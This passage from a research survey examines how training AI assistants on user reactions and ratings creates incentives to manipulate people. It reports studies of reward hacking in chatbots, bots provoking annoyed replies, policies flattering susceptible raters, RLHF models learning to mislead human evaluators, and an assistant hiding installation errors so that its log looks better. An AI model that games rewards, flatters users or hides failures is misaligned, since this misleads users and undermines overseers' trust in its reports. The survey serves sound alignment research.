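- To score sentiment, a program predicted which of 64 emojis suited the user's message and added up weights that the team had given the emojis.
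- To score laughter, it counted how often the user typed "ha".
- To score engagement, it counted the user's words and the turns in the conversation.
- A further reward depended on whether the user's most positive moment came after the most negative one.

The last of these can be computed from the text alone, but it rewards a change in the mood the person expresses. In principle, a bot could earn this reward by upsetting someone and then consoling her. *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (2025) proposes a similar signal, "Sentiment Delta", for chatbots that recommend products or films, alongside signals for engagement and staying on topic.

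Jaques and colleagues also rewarded the bots for asking questions, which a bot can do without the user's help. This reward led to the clearest reward hacking they found. Bots trained without a penalty for straying from ordinary language asked a question in every turn and padded each message to the maximum length, with lines such as "where did you say to me?". With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible sentences, but every model trained on users' reactions became more cheerful and supportive, and the one trained only on laughter became the most cheerful.

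Cheerfulness may have made the bots better company. Among the bots trained on a single reward, the one trained on users' sentiment got the highest total rating from the people who chatted with it. It scored 15.4 out of 35, compared with 13.0 for the one trained on users' up and down votes, though the margins of error were wide. But Jaques and colleagues also found that their trained bots drew better reactions than the model they had started from without getting higher ratings for quality. A developer who watched only the score for replies would have seen an improvement that the participants did not report.

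Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, found worse side effects with some signals. They took 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, and labelled each one good or bad according to what the user did next. They then trained a classifier to predict the label from the conversation so far and the bot's message. To choose a reply, the new bot drafted 20 candidates and sent the one with the highest predicted score. The classifier's input does not include the user's next message, so its score depends only on text that already exists. But the classifier was trained on people's reactions, much as a reward model can be trained on their explicit ratings.

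The table compares three of these signals with the original bot. Paid annotators judged the comparisons, and the win rate is the percentage that the new response won minus the percentage it lost.

| What counted as a good message | Win rate | Controversial responses | Unfriendly responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (original bot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replied at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user replied with at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
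| The user replied joyfully, with at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Pang and colleagues suspect that the bot was provoking people to get another reply. Annoyance is also a change in mental state, and a signal that records only whether someone replied is the same for annoyance and interest. The joy signal had the opposite effect, halving the share of controversial responses. But the team notes that a bot that avoids controversy may keep people from discussing social injustice or their own misfortunes. These effects appeared even though the team only chose among drafts. The team warns that reinforcement learning might need extra protection against gaming because the classifiers are imperfect.

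### Scoring a simulated future

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, reward a message for what happens afterwards because they want assistants to ask more questions. Ordinary training scores one response at a time, and a question scores badly because it doesn't answer anything. Their "multiturn-aware reward" for the message mⱼ is instead the expected score of the longer conversation it leads to:

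MR(mⱼ) = E[R*(conversation up to mⱼ, plus the turns that follow | g)],

where g is the user's goal and R* scores a whole conversation. To estimate this, they have GPT-4o-mini play the user for at most two more turns and average over three such continuations. R* adds up task success and a language model's judgement of how engaging the conversation was, from 0 to 1, then subtracts a penalty for length. For a maths problem, task success means that the last answer in the conversation matches a reference solution.

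In one example, the user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One response supplies code based on wrong guesses about what the user wants, while the other asks about those details first. A score for immediate task success gives both zero, because the first is wrong and the second contains no solution. If the score also includes the next two turns, the response that asks scores much higher, because the user's answer leads to correct code.

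Here the developers have good reason to reward an effect on the person. A question from the assistant can lead her to clarify a vague wish or work out what she wants. In a trial with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, one participant praised the trained model for "making you think of things you never thought of". Participants were 17.6% more satisfied with the trained model than with the comparison models, and spent 10.4% less time on the task.

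The policy influences every simulated reply, but the user's mood can affect this score in only a few ways. The simulated user has a fixed goal, and a reference solution doesn't change with her mood. The judge is instructed to assess how well the assistant engages with the user's needs, so her thanks don't directly raise the score.

In principle, an assistant could still raise its reward by persuading the simulated user to accept a mediocre draft. In document writing, the simulated user ends the chat once it accepts the draft, and its instructions allow for a user who doesn't notice mistakes. Early acceptance shortens the conversation and so reduces the length penalty. Wu and colleagues set that penalty at 0.0001 per token for documents (a token is a word or part of one), so using 1,000 fewer tokens reduces it by 0.1, a tenth of the largest score the judge can give. Whether this outweighs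 the loss in quality depends on how much another revision would have improved the document.

### The next message as a training signal

A person's reply can contain facts as well as feelings. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019) had annotators rate the responses of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and told them to consider whether the user then became frustrated or rephrased the request. In a small study with eight users, these ratings correlated with the users' own at 0.76. The researchers' software for predicting the ratings also checked for rephrasing by measuring the similarity of consecutive requests.

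Language models can now search logs for such evidence. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) prompt a model to find feedback in users' messages and classify it as praise, a repeated or rephrased request, a request for clarification, or a complaint with or without a correction. They drop the praise because they want to know what to fix. A second model then removes feedback that wouldn't apply to everyone who asked the same question, such as a comment that a pasta recipe should have been vegan. This left 47.9% of the feedback that wasn't praise.

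Dropping the praise also removes the reward for making someone grateful. "No, I meant Murray Avenue" shows what the person meant before the assistant replied, whereas "Thanks, that's wonderful" contains little except their reaction to the reply. But a policy can still gain by preventing complaints. Someone who wrongly believes her hotel is quiet has no reason to complain until she gets there, so a method that learns only from complaints still favours the message that misled her.

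Researchers disagree about how useful this feedback is. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether the content of a user's feedback improves a model more than knowing only whether the feedback was positive or negative. The content helped on a test with short questions but not on a test with longer, more complex questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave models faulty responses from real conversations to revise. A strong model fixed the problem 89% of the time when it had the user's complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a weaker model, the rates were 53% and 26%.

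The method of Kleine Buening and colleagues gives no points for thanks. It is based on what the model would have written if it had seen the user's next message first. But that message still depends on the user's mental state. If flattery has left Maya wanting more encouragement and she asks for it, training may make encouraging words more likely.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study subtler reactions, such as clicks, copies and skips. They note that a missing reaction doesn't prove dislike, and that some responses are more likely than others to get any reaction. Their reward model sorts its training examples into four hidden groups to correct for this. Such a correction can keep the reward model from treating every silent user as dissatisfied, but it would not lower the reward for an answer whose flattery made people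 like it.

A developer can also score a response using hypothetical replies instead of the person's own. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT* (2020) uses a language model to calculate how likely certain replies are, and a response counts as more interesting if it makes a reply like "Wow! Very interesting." more likely. Changing the real person can't raise this score, because the calculation doesn't involve her. The score can still favour flattery if the language model predicts that flattered users write praise.

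### Swapping and masking the replies

A developer can test whether an evaluator rewards the person's replies by changing those replies while keeping the assistant's messages fixed. In a masking test, the evaluator scores the transcript with the replies and then without them. In a swap test, it scores the same assistant messages with a delighted reply and then with a flat one. If the score stays the same across many varied conversations, the evaluator probably doesn't reward pleased replies.

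The original reply and its replacement should report the same facts. If "That's exactly what I needed" replaces "You used the wrong interest rate", the swap removes a fact as well as changing the tone, and a good evaluator should change its score. Both replies must also fit whatever the assistant writes next, which is easiest to arrange by swapping the last reply in the log. Masking has a similar problem, because an assistant that writes "You're welcome!" reveals the hidden thanks.

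In Maya's case, the swap test would show a difference of 2 points for every message, which is the size of the bonus. The incentive also depends on how much the message affects her mood and how much her mood affects her replies. A simulated user lets a developer measure these effects separately. The simulator that Wu and colleagues use writes a private "thought" before each reply. A developer could replace that thought with a more cheerful one, leave the transcript unchanged and have the simulator write its reply again. With Maya's numbers, going from not elated to elated would raise the average score by 1 point. Comparing message C with message A, and letting each produce its own mood, would show that the compliment adds 0.4 points. These results would apply to real people only to the extent that the simulator reacts as they do.

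Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Turing*, ran a masking test on human judges, though their aim was to show that judges should see the user's replies. Four of these researchers rated 120 responses from 1 to 5 for how well they satisfied the user, once with only the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next turn as well. Seeing the next turn lowered the score in 35.0% of cases and raised it in 18.6%. It also made the raters agree with each other more. For calls to a bus information line, their agreement rose from 0.36 to 0.62, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

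Raters can agree more and still misread the replies. In one example, a person asks how hard a climb will be and is told it is very difficult because there are few places for hands and feet. The rater gave this response a 5, then lowered it to a 3 after seeing the person's next turn, "What did you do last week?" The person may have lost interest, or the answer may have told them all they wanted to know.

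Eskenazi and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the scores that raters gave after seeing the next turn. Given only the user's reply, it was right 60.3% of the time. Given the response and the user's previous turn instead, it was right 54.6% of the time. Part of this advantage was inevitable, since the raters had used the reply to decide on the score. The team suggests that a satisfaction model might need only the user's replies as input. If such a model supplied the reward, the assistant could raise its score only by influencing what the person wrote.

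### What masking loses

The person's reply is often the only evidence that the assistant's help worked. If an assistant advises someone to restart her printer, the transcript doesn't show whether that solved the problem until she replies, "It's printing now."

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured what a judge can miss when it doesn't see the user's feedback. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and planted errors to make four faulty versions of each. One kind of error removed an essential detail, such as the part of a database command that limits which accounts it deletes. A language model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with simulated feedback explaining the fix and once without. A stronger model compared the two revisions, with only the question as context.

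The better of the two revising models produced 205 cases in which only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. The judge preferred that revision in only 54.6% of them, and in the rest it called a tie or chose the answer that was still wrong. When the feedback came from real conversations, the judge preferred the corrected answer in 34% of such cases. The 34% figure is less certain because the automatic check for whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed poorly with a human annotator on those conversations.

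The judge could recognise the planted errors when little else differed between the two answers, choosing the original over the faulty copy at least 96.6% of the time. It did much worse when the two revisions differed in many ways, and the team's analysis suggests it then gave too much weight to style.

The judge here lacked information about the error, which the user had supplied before the model wrote its revision. The developer can therefore show an evaluator the complaint that prompted a revision and hide the reply that came after it. The revision can't have caused the earlier complaint, so hiding only the later replies keeps this evidence and removes the reward for gratitude. The developer also has to give earlier messages no credit for later scores. Otherwise a policy could gain by making a mistake that the person is sure to notice and then correcting it.

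Hiding only the person's later replies doesn't solve the printer case, because those replies contain the evidence that the advice worked. She may well say the printer works in the same sentence as her thanks, so an evaluator shown that evidence will also see the thanks unless someone separates the two first.

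## How do outside annotators' ratings differ from participants' ratings?

Participants and outside annotators often rate the same conversation differently, partly because they have different information and standards, and partly because both rate inconsistently. For example, a participant who restarted her printer knows whether it then printed, but an annotator knows only if she said so in the conversation. These differences can be mistaken for the effect of a changed mental state, because only the participant went through the conversation.

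### What each rater knows

A participant knows what she wanted, including the parts she never typed. She knows how long she waited for an answer and how she felt when she read it. If she rates late enough, she may also know whether the advice worked. But she can see very little of what the assistant does outside the chat. For example, the simulated users in the booking environment of Williams and colleagues couldn't see the assistant's calls to the booking system, so they couldn't tell when the assistant claimed success after a failed call.

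An annotator has the log, a set of guidelines and usually many other logs for comparison. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) showed annotators the whole dialogue before asking them to rate its first turn, whereas a participant who is still talking has seen only the turns so far. An annotator can also catch the false claim if the developer includes the booking system's error messages in the log.

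Researchers often ask annotators to imagine that they are the participant. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) describes a typical design, in which three annotators per dialogue answered the same questions as the participants, as if they had been the users. This instruction doesn't tell annotators what the participant hoped for or how patient she is, so they have to guess.

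Researchers use annotators mainly because they are cheap and available. In *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) point out that callers to a telephone service would have to press a key or speak after every exchange to rate it, which makes the call longer and may discourage them from calling again. They concede that only users can say how satisfied they are, but still recommend experts' ratings in general.

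### What a figure for agreement measures

Ultes and colleagues based that recommendation on a laboratory study in which 38 people made 128 calls to a bus information system. The callers rated the system from 1 to 5 during each call, and advanced students of computer science and engineering later rated the recordings. Across 2,897 exchanges, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66 and a kappa of 0.5, where a kappa of 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

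The correlation measures whether the ratings rise and fall together. Ultes and colleagues note that two sets of ratings can correlate perfectly without ever agreeing, for instance if one is always a point higher. So if a charming manner added one point to every caller's rating, the correlation with the students' ratings would stay the same. Kappa would change, but it would also change if the callers were more lenient than the students.

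The team also trained programs to predict the callers' ratings. The best one, trained on the callers' own ratings, had an accuracy of 50%, averaged over the five grades. The same method trained on the students' ratings had an accuracy of 34%, but its predictions correlated with the callers' ratings almost as strongly (0.59 against 0.61). The students seem to have known fairly well which exchanges callers preferred, but not which grade callers would give them.

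### Annotators who disagree with each other

Bodigutla and colleagues compared two rating schemes on Amazon's Alexa. The correlation of 0.76 between annotators' and users' ratings came from Response Quality, in which annotators judged each response by itself. In Interaction Quality, they judged the whole interaction up to that point and had to decide when the user had moved on to a new goal. The students who rated the bus calls also used Interaction Quality, but on Alexa, where one conversation can go from music to the calendar to the weather, the correlation was only 0.32. Users rated in the corresponding way in each half of the study, so the harder task of judging whole interactions may have affected their ratings too.

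Part of the drop came from disagreement among the annotators. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.94 under Response Quality and at 0.20 under Interaction Quality. If k annotators correlate with each other at r and their errors are independent, the average of their ratings cannot be expected to correlate with anything else at more than

√(kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

Each scheme had three annotators, so the ceiling is about 0.99 for Response Quality and 0.65 for Interaction Quality. Correcting for the annotators' noise would raise the 0.32 for Interaction Quality only to about 0.49, so noise explains some of the gap there and almost none of it for Response Quality. The rest could come from inconsistency in the users' ratings or from a real difference of opinion between users and annotators.

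Annotators disagree even more about social chatbots. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, started from 1,920 conversations in which people acted out an emotional situation with one of four chatbots and then rated it. They paid outside annotators to read these conversations and answer the same questions. Agreement among the annotators ranged from 0.05 for politeness to 0.11 for overall quality, where 0 again means chance-level agreement. The annotators' ratings of individual conversations correlated with the participants' ratings at 0.32.

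GPT-4, given detailed instructions, reached 0.58 on the same conversations. It too had only the transcript, so the transcript must contain information about participants' ratings that the human readers missed. The low human figure is therefore poor evidence that participants were responding to something outside the transcript.

Most of these problems don't show up in averages. When Svikhnushina and Pu compared average scores for the chatbots, outsiders' and participants' ratings correlated at 0.97. Outsiders' ratings may be good enough for choosing between two chatbots, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each conversation. Svikhnushina and Pu conclude that developers should prioritize participants' ratings because they capture the experience better. That is reasonable for evaluating a finished product, but a training reward that follows people's feelings more closely also rewards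 the policy more for influencing those feelings.

### What the recording leaves out

Outsiders miss some of what a participant feels even when they can see the participant's face. In *Analyzing Differences in Subjective Annotations by Participants and Third-party Annotators*, Komatani, Takeda and Okada (2023) analysed conversations of 15 to 20 minutes between members of the public and an on-screen character controlled by a hidden operator. Afterwards, 60 participants watched the video of their own conversation and rated their enjoyment of each exchange from 1 to 7. Five outsiders rated the same videos. The correlation between the outsiders' average ratings and a participant's own was typically 0.43, but it ranged from 0.01 to 0.79 across participants.

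Komatani and colleagues suggest that participants don't always show what they feel. They cite earlier work in which software estimated outside annotators' ratings from the recordings more accurately than participants' own ratings. Adding physiological signals improved the estimates of participants' ratings, so those ratings reflected something in the participants that the camera and microphone didn't capture.

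In a larger group of 155 people, participants and outsiders also answered 18 questions about the conversation. They agreed most on whether it was unsatisfying (a correlation of 0.38) or engrossing (0.35) and hardly at all on whether it was positive (0.09) or cooperative (0.07). A single dimension, roughly from good to bad, accounted for 79% of the variation in the outsiders' answers and 48% of the variation in the participants'. Komatani and colleagues infer that outsiders rely on simpler impressions. They may be right, but the outsiders' answers were averages over five people. Averaging removes individual quirks, so one dimension would account for more of the variation even if outsiders' impressions were no simpler.

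A participant's rating does not directly measure her feelings. Irfan, Miniota and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)*, had three annotators watch 25 older adults talk to a robot for about seven minutes each. One participant brought up UFOs, and the robot kept asking why they believed in them. The participant asked to change the subject, fidgeted and turned to the experimenters for help, but then rated the conversation highly. The researchers suspect that the participant wanted to please them or was influenced by the novelty of talking to a robot. Another participant laughed off the robot's failures, so the annotators gave the conversation a good score, but the participant did not.

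Overall, the annotators' scores correlated at 0.36 with the average of the participants' answers. With only 25 people, the true value could be anywhere from about zero to 0.66.

### Patience with long answers

In the study by Chu and colleagues, 51 people brought their own questions to a search service, and 25 others acted as the search system, looking up answers and sending them by chat. The users rated each dialogue from 0 to 4 when it ended, and three outsiders rated it later. The outsiders' median rating matched the user's in 33.3% of dialogues. The figure rises to 61.6% if "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" count as the same grade, so much of the disagreement was over which of those two grades to give.

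Chu and colleagues then asked the outsiders to reconsider the dialogues on which they had disagreed, first alone and then while looking at each other's ratings. Agreement among the outsiders rose from −0.13, slightly worse than chance, to 0.40, but their exact agreement with users rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%. The outsiders had moved towards a shared standard that differed from the users'. Majority votes were also an unreliable guide to users' ratings. When two outsiders gave the same grade and the third gave another, the user agreed with the third 37% of the time.

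In 33 dialogues, the user's and the outsiders' ratings differed by at least two points, and Chu and colleagues looked for reasons in the comments both had left. The user gave the lower rating in 29 of these dialogues. Eight of these users thought the answers were too short to be useful, and three thought they were too long to be worth reading. The team attributes the differences mainly to how much patience people had with the length of an answer. Eight users gave no reason, and two complained that replies came too slowly, which someone reading the log afterwards might not notice.

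Participants thus gave lower ratings than outside annotators in most of the large disagreements. This shows that taking part in a conversation doesn't in itself make someone rate it generously. It isn't evidence that flattery is ineffective, because nobody had trained the people playing the search system to get high ratings.

Outside annotators can apply different standards to the same conversation. *DCH-2* (2021), a collection of customers' conversations with helpdesks, has ratings from 19 or 20 annotators for each conversation. When a helpdesk answers a complaint about a software bug by promising to fix it in the next version, some annotators find that acceptable and others don't. They all read the same text and none of them was the customer, so the disagreement comes from their standards.

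### The same transcript in two states of mind

A low correlation between participants' and annotators' ratings could have several causes other than a change in the participants' mental state, and a high correlation doesn't rule out such a change. In the study by Bodigutla and colleagues, the annotators also used the user's next reply, so a user's delight could have raised her own rating and, through her reply, the annotators' ratings too.

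To isolate the effect of the participant's state, an experimenter would have to keep the transcript fixed and assign the state at random. Every participant could receive the same prepared messages from the assistant and send the same prepared replies. If participants wrote their own replies, their moods would affect the replies and the transcripts would differ. Just before the rating, a random half would watch a cheerful film clip and the others a dull one. All of them would report their mood so the experimenter could check that the clips had worked.

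In the notation R(h, m), the experiment estimates

E[R(h, m) | cheerful clip] − E[R(h, m) | dull clip]

for a fixed h. Random assignment means that the two groups have, on average, the same standards and the same knowledge, and random errors average out in a large enough sample. Any remaining difference comes from the clips. For Maya, it would be 3 points if the cheerful clip always elated her and the dull one never did.

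This would still not show that an assistant can produce the change. That would require a second trial that varied the assistant's messages and measured people's moods. Multiplying the two results would give the part of the rating that the assistant earned by changing the person, which was 1.2 points for the idle compliment to Maya. This assumes that a good mood from a film affects ratings the same way as one from a compliment.

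Asking the same people to rate the same conversation twice would show how much of the gap is noise. Telling annotators what the participant wanted and whether the help worked would show how much comes from missing information. To measure differences in standards, researchers could have each person take part in some conversations and annotate others, since someone who dislikes long answers should mark them down in both roles.

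None of these agreement studies randomised the participant's state while holding the text fixed. Svikhnushina and Pu's data come closest, because the participants had acted out either happy or unhappy situations. The kind of situation affected how participants rated the chatbots but had no detectable effect on how outsiders rated them. However, it also changed what the participants and chatbots wrote, and the outsiders' ratings were so inconsistent that a real effect could have gone undetected. Cheng and colleagues ran a cleaner trial, in which they attributed identical replies to either a person or an AI system, but it varied a belief instead of a mood and included no outside annotators.

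### Why it helps that the annotator is anonymous

Outside annotators have another advantage, even if their ratings are no more accurate than participants' ratings. As Williams and colleagues point out, a policy can't tailor its messages to a judge it has no information about.

Suppose everyone rates candid advice 6. One rater in twenty loves flattery and rates it 9, and the others rate it 3. If an outside annotator drawn at random from this pool judges the conversation, flattery has an expected rating of 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 3 = 3.3, so the policy does better with candour. Flattery would do better only if more than half of the pool loved it.

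If participants do the rating, their messages may reveal which of them love flattery. A policy that can detect this will flatter the one in twenty who do and be candid with everyone else, for an average rating of 0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 6 = 6.15. Training favours this over candour with everyone, which averages only slightly less, at 6, and the people who love flattery then get nothing else. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, policies learned to single out susceptible users even when they made up only 2% of the total.

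The argument concerns tastes and weaknesses the rater already has, so it applies even if conversations never change anyone's mental state. But if most annotators give longer answers higher marks, the policy doesn't need information about which of them will read its answer.

The protection depends on a large and varied pool of annotators. If the same three annotators rate everything, training can learn their average taste from their scores, without any other information about them. If one language model judges every conversation, its peculiarities affect every reward. Williams and colleagues extend their argument to language-model judges, but only to a population of them.

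Asking annotators to imagine being the participant weakens the protection in another way. If the log makes it obvious that the participant wants praise, an annotator who follows the instruction may reward praise on her behalf, and the policy can then adapt to the participant.

### Paid workers who take part

The main exception Williams and colleagues give is the procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). Paid workers chatted with a model, which offered two responses at each turn. The workers chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. Their messages can therefore reveal their tastes to the model they are judging.

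Bai and colleagues told these workers that lying isn't helpful and that they should try to reward only responses that were both honest and helpful. Ordinary users don't get this instruction. The team thinks it explains why its models became somewhat more honest, but workers can follow it only when they recognise a lie.

Choosing between two responses also removes one effect of mood. If Maya is elated and would give any response three extra points, both responses gain equally and her choice stays the same. A change of belief can still alter her choice. If the earlier turns have convinced her that her business plan is sound, she may now prefer the response that agrees with her, although she would have chosen the critical one at the start.

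Paid workers may also lack some of the knowledge that makes participants' ratings valuable. A worker who asks about a made-up printer problem because she is paid to start a conversation can't find out whether the advice works.

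## Can an outside evaluator be influenced as well?

Reading a conversation can change an outside annotator's mind too. If the log contains a persuasive argument for Maya's business plan, an annotator may believe that the plan is sound by the time she scores the conversation. Her score then depends on her own mental state, just as Maya's rating depends on hers. So it isn't obvious that replacing Maya with a stranger removes the reward for changing the rater's mind.

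### A new reader for every conversation

The reply to this objection depends on how the developer chooses annotators. Let n be an annotator's mental state when she opens the log, and D(n) the probability of each such state. Reading the transcript h moves her from n to n′ with probability K(n′ | n, h), and she then gives the score S(h, n′). The average score over all annotators is

R̄(h) = Σₙ D(n) Σₙ′ K(n′ | n, h) S(h, n′).

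The *fresh-draw condition* holds if a newly drawn annotator judges each conversation and D does not depend on the policy. The expected score is then a fixed function of the transcript. The annotator's mental state still changes as she reads, but only as a step in computing that function.

Suppose half the annotators arrive alert and the other half tired. A persuasive but mistaken answer convinces 20% of the alert ones and 60% of the tired ones, or 40% overall. Those it convinces give it 9 and the others give it 4, so its expected score is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6. If everyone gives a correct but hesitant answer 5.5, training favours the mistaken one. But each log goes to a new annotator, who is equally likely to be alert or tired, so the mistaken answer's expected score stays at 6 however many people it has already convinced.

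The policy can therefore exploit errors in the function R̄, including those that arise when a text easily persuades its readers. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the policy still has an instrumental control incentive on the annotator's state while she reads. But it gains nothing from a change in her state lasting after she has given her score.

If a new user rated every conversation, the expected rating given the transcript would also be a fixed function of h, but that function would include the mind of the person the policy is supposed to help. A policy that raises Maya's rating by changing her has changed that person, whereas an annotator who is influenced has changed her mind about somebody else's conversation. A developer can also replace an annotator after one log, but can't replace the users who come back.

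### Annotators who come back

Real annotators usually judge many logs. If the same person judges a policy's outputs for weeks, the earlier outputs affect her state when she opens the next one, so D depends on the policy. She may come to trust the policy's confident tone, or notice that it invents references and become stricter. She may also grade each output against the previous ones, as the trainers of the virtual dog did.

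Annotators also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records of people who each labelled 200 images in sequence. It identifies 18 annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session, some of whom also failed attention checks. This kind of drift makes scores less accurate, but the policy's outputs don't cause it, so the policy can't benefit from causing it.

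Standards can also rise across a whole population. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Among votes from the same internet address on the same pair, it rose by 2.30 points a month.

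These voters write the prompts, so they are participants, but outside annotators' standards could rise in the same way. Hiring new annotators might not help, because newcomers to the site were also stricter on their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived. They may have raised their standards by using better AI systems elsewhere. If so, a widely used assistant could affect the standards of people who have never annotated its outputs, and the fresh-draw condition would fail even with a new annotator every time. Chen and colleagues had no record of which other systems the voters used, so they couldn't test this.

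Comparisons between two answers were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A developer who needs absolute scores can estimate the drift from models that haven't changed and subtract it. When Chen and colleagues did this for 18 models, using only votes on pairs that didn't include the model being corrected, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

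Even if annotators' standards depend on the policy, training that treats each conversation as a separate episode does not reward a message for making an annotator rate next week's logs more generously. The developer can still reward this influence unintentionally, for instance by running several versions of a policy for a month, each with its own annotators, and keeping the version with the highest scores at the end.

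### Approving wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether a policy can learn to exploit evaluators' errors through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training.

In the reading task, the model received a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In separate runs, the team trained it against a reward model that had learned from people's judgements of such arguments and another that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests, which averaged 34 per program. The team based the training reward only on whether the program passed the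 two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

For the evaluation, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

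Human approval rose in every setting, but the share of correct outputs barely improved. In the table, "wrong outputs accepted" covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
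| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed all the tests the evaluators thought of. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program, but only the original model's program failed the first test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

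The training rewards came from networks and tests, so the policy could not have earned more reward by changing the people who later judged it. It misled them because it learned to exploit weaknesses that those rewards shared with human readers. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, outputs became more accurate and people's acceptance of wrong ones rose much less.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that errors in the set-up caused much of this result. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The policy saw fewer than 500 tokens of the passage, and in about 87% of cases those tokens didn't include the information needed to answer. Because the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and wasn't rewarded for finding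 it, it had little to learn except how to persuade.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes, this time using full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; in the original, it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result.

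In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, Wen's team replies that cutting long texts is common in practice. They also say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The critique makes the reading results weak evidence about well-built training, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The evaluators in that study had the passages, so those outputs did mislead more readers. The programming result is harder to dismiss, although roughly a third of its problem descriptions were also cut short. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

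### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

A policy can also mislead an evaluator who reasons sensibly about what she sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models a policy that sees everything and an evaluator who sees only a log. The evaluator can't observe G, the true value of what happened, so she averages the values of the events that could have produced the log, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. Lang and colleagues call this average G_obs, and standard training maximizes it.

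The evaluator overestimates by max(0, G_obs − G) and underestimates by max(0, G − G_obs). By comparing the averages of these errors under two policies, Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure:

- A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, compared with a reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average G_obs.
- It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower average G.

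In the second case, the evaluator gets better information, but providing it sacrifices too much else. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

In the main example, an assistant installs drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, software for running calculations on the card. Success brings the total to 11 and failure brings it to −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure brings the total to −5 because the user doesn't find out about it. The log then shows only that the drivers work, exactly as if the assistant had stopped after installing them.

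Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees the short log thinks the assistant is equally likely to have stopped or to have hidden a failure. She values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| After installing the drivers, the assistant | Average true value (G) | Average value to the evaluator (G_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
| tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
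| tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

For hiding errors, the last column is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Training therefore favours hiding errors, although showing them is worth more. This is deceptive inflation, because the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5. Training stops favouring hiding errors if the evaluator assigns a probability above 5/6 to a hidden failure, because the short log then looks worse to her than an open failure.

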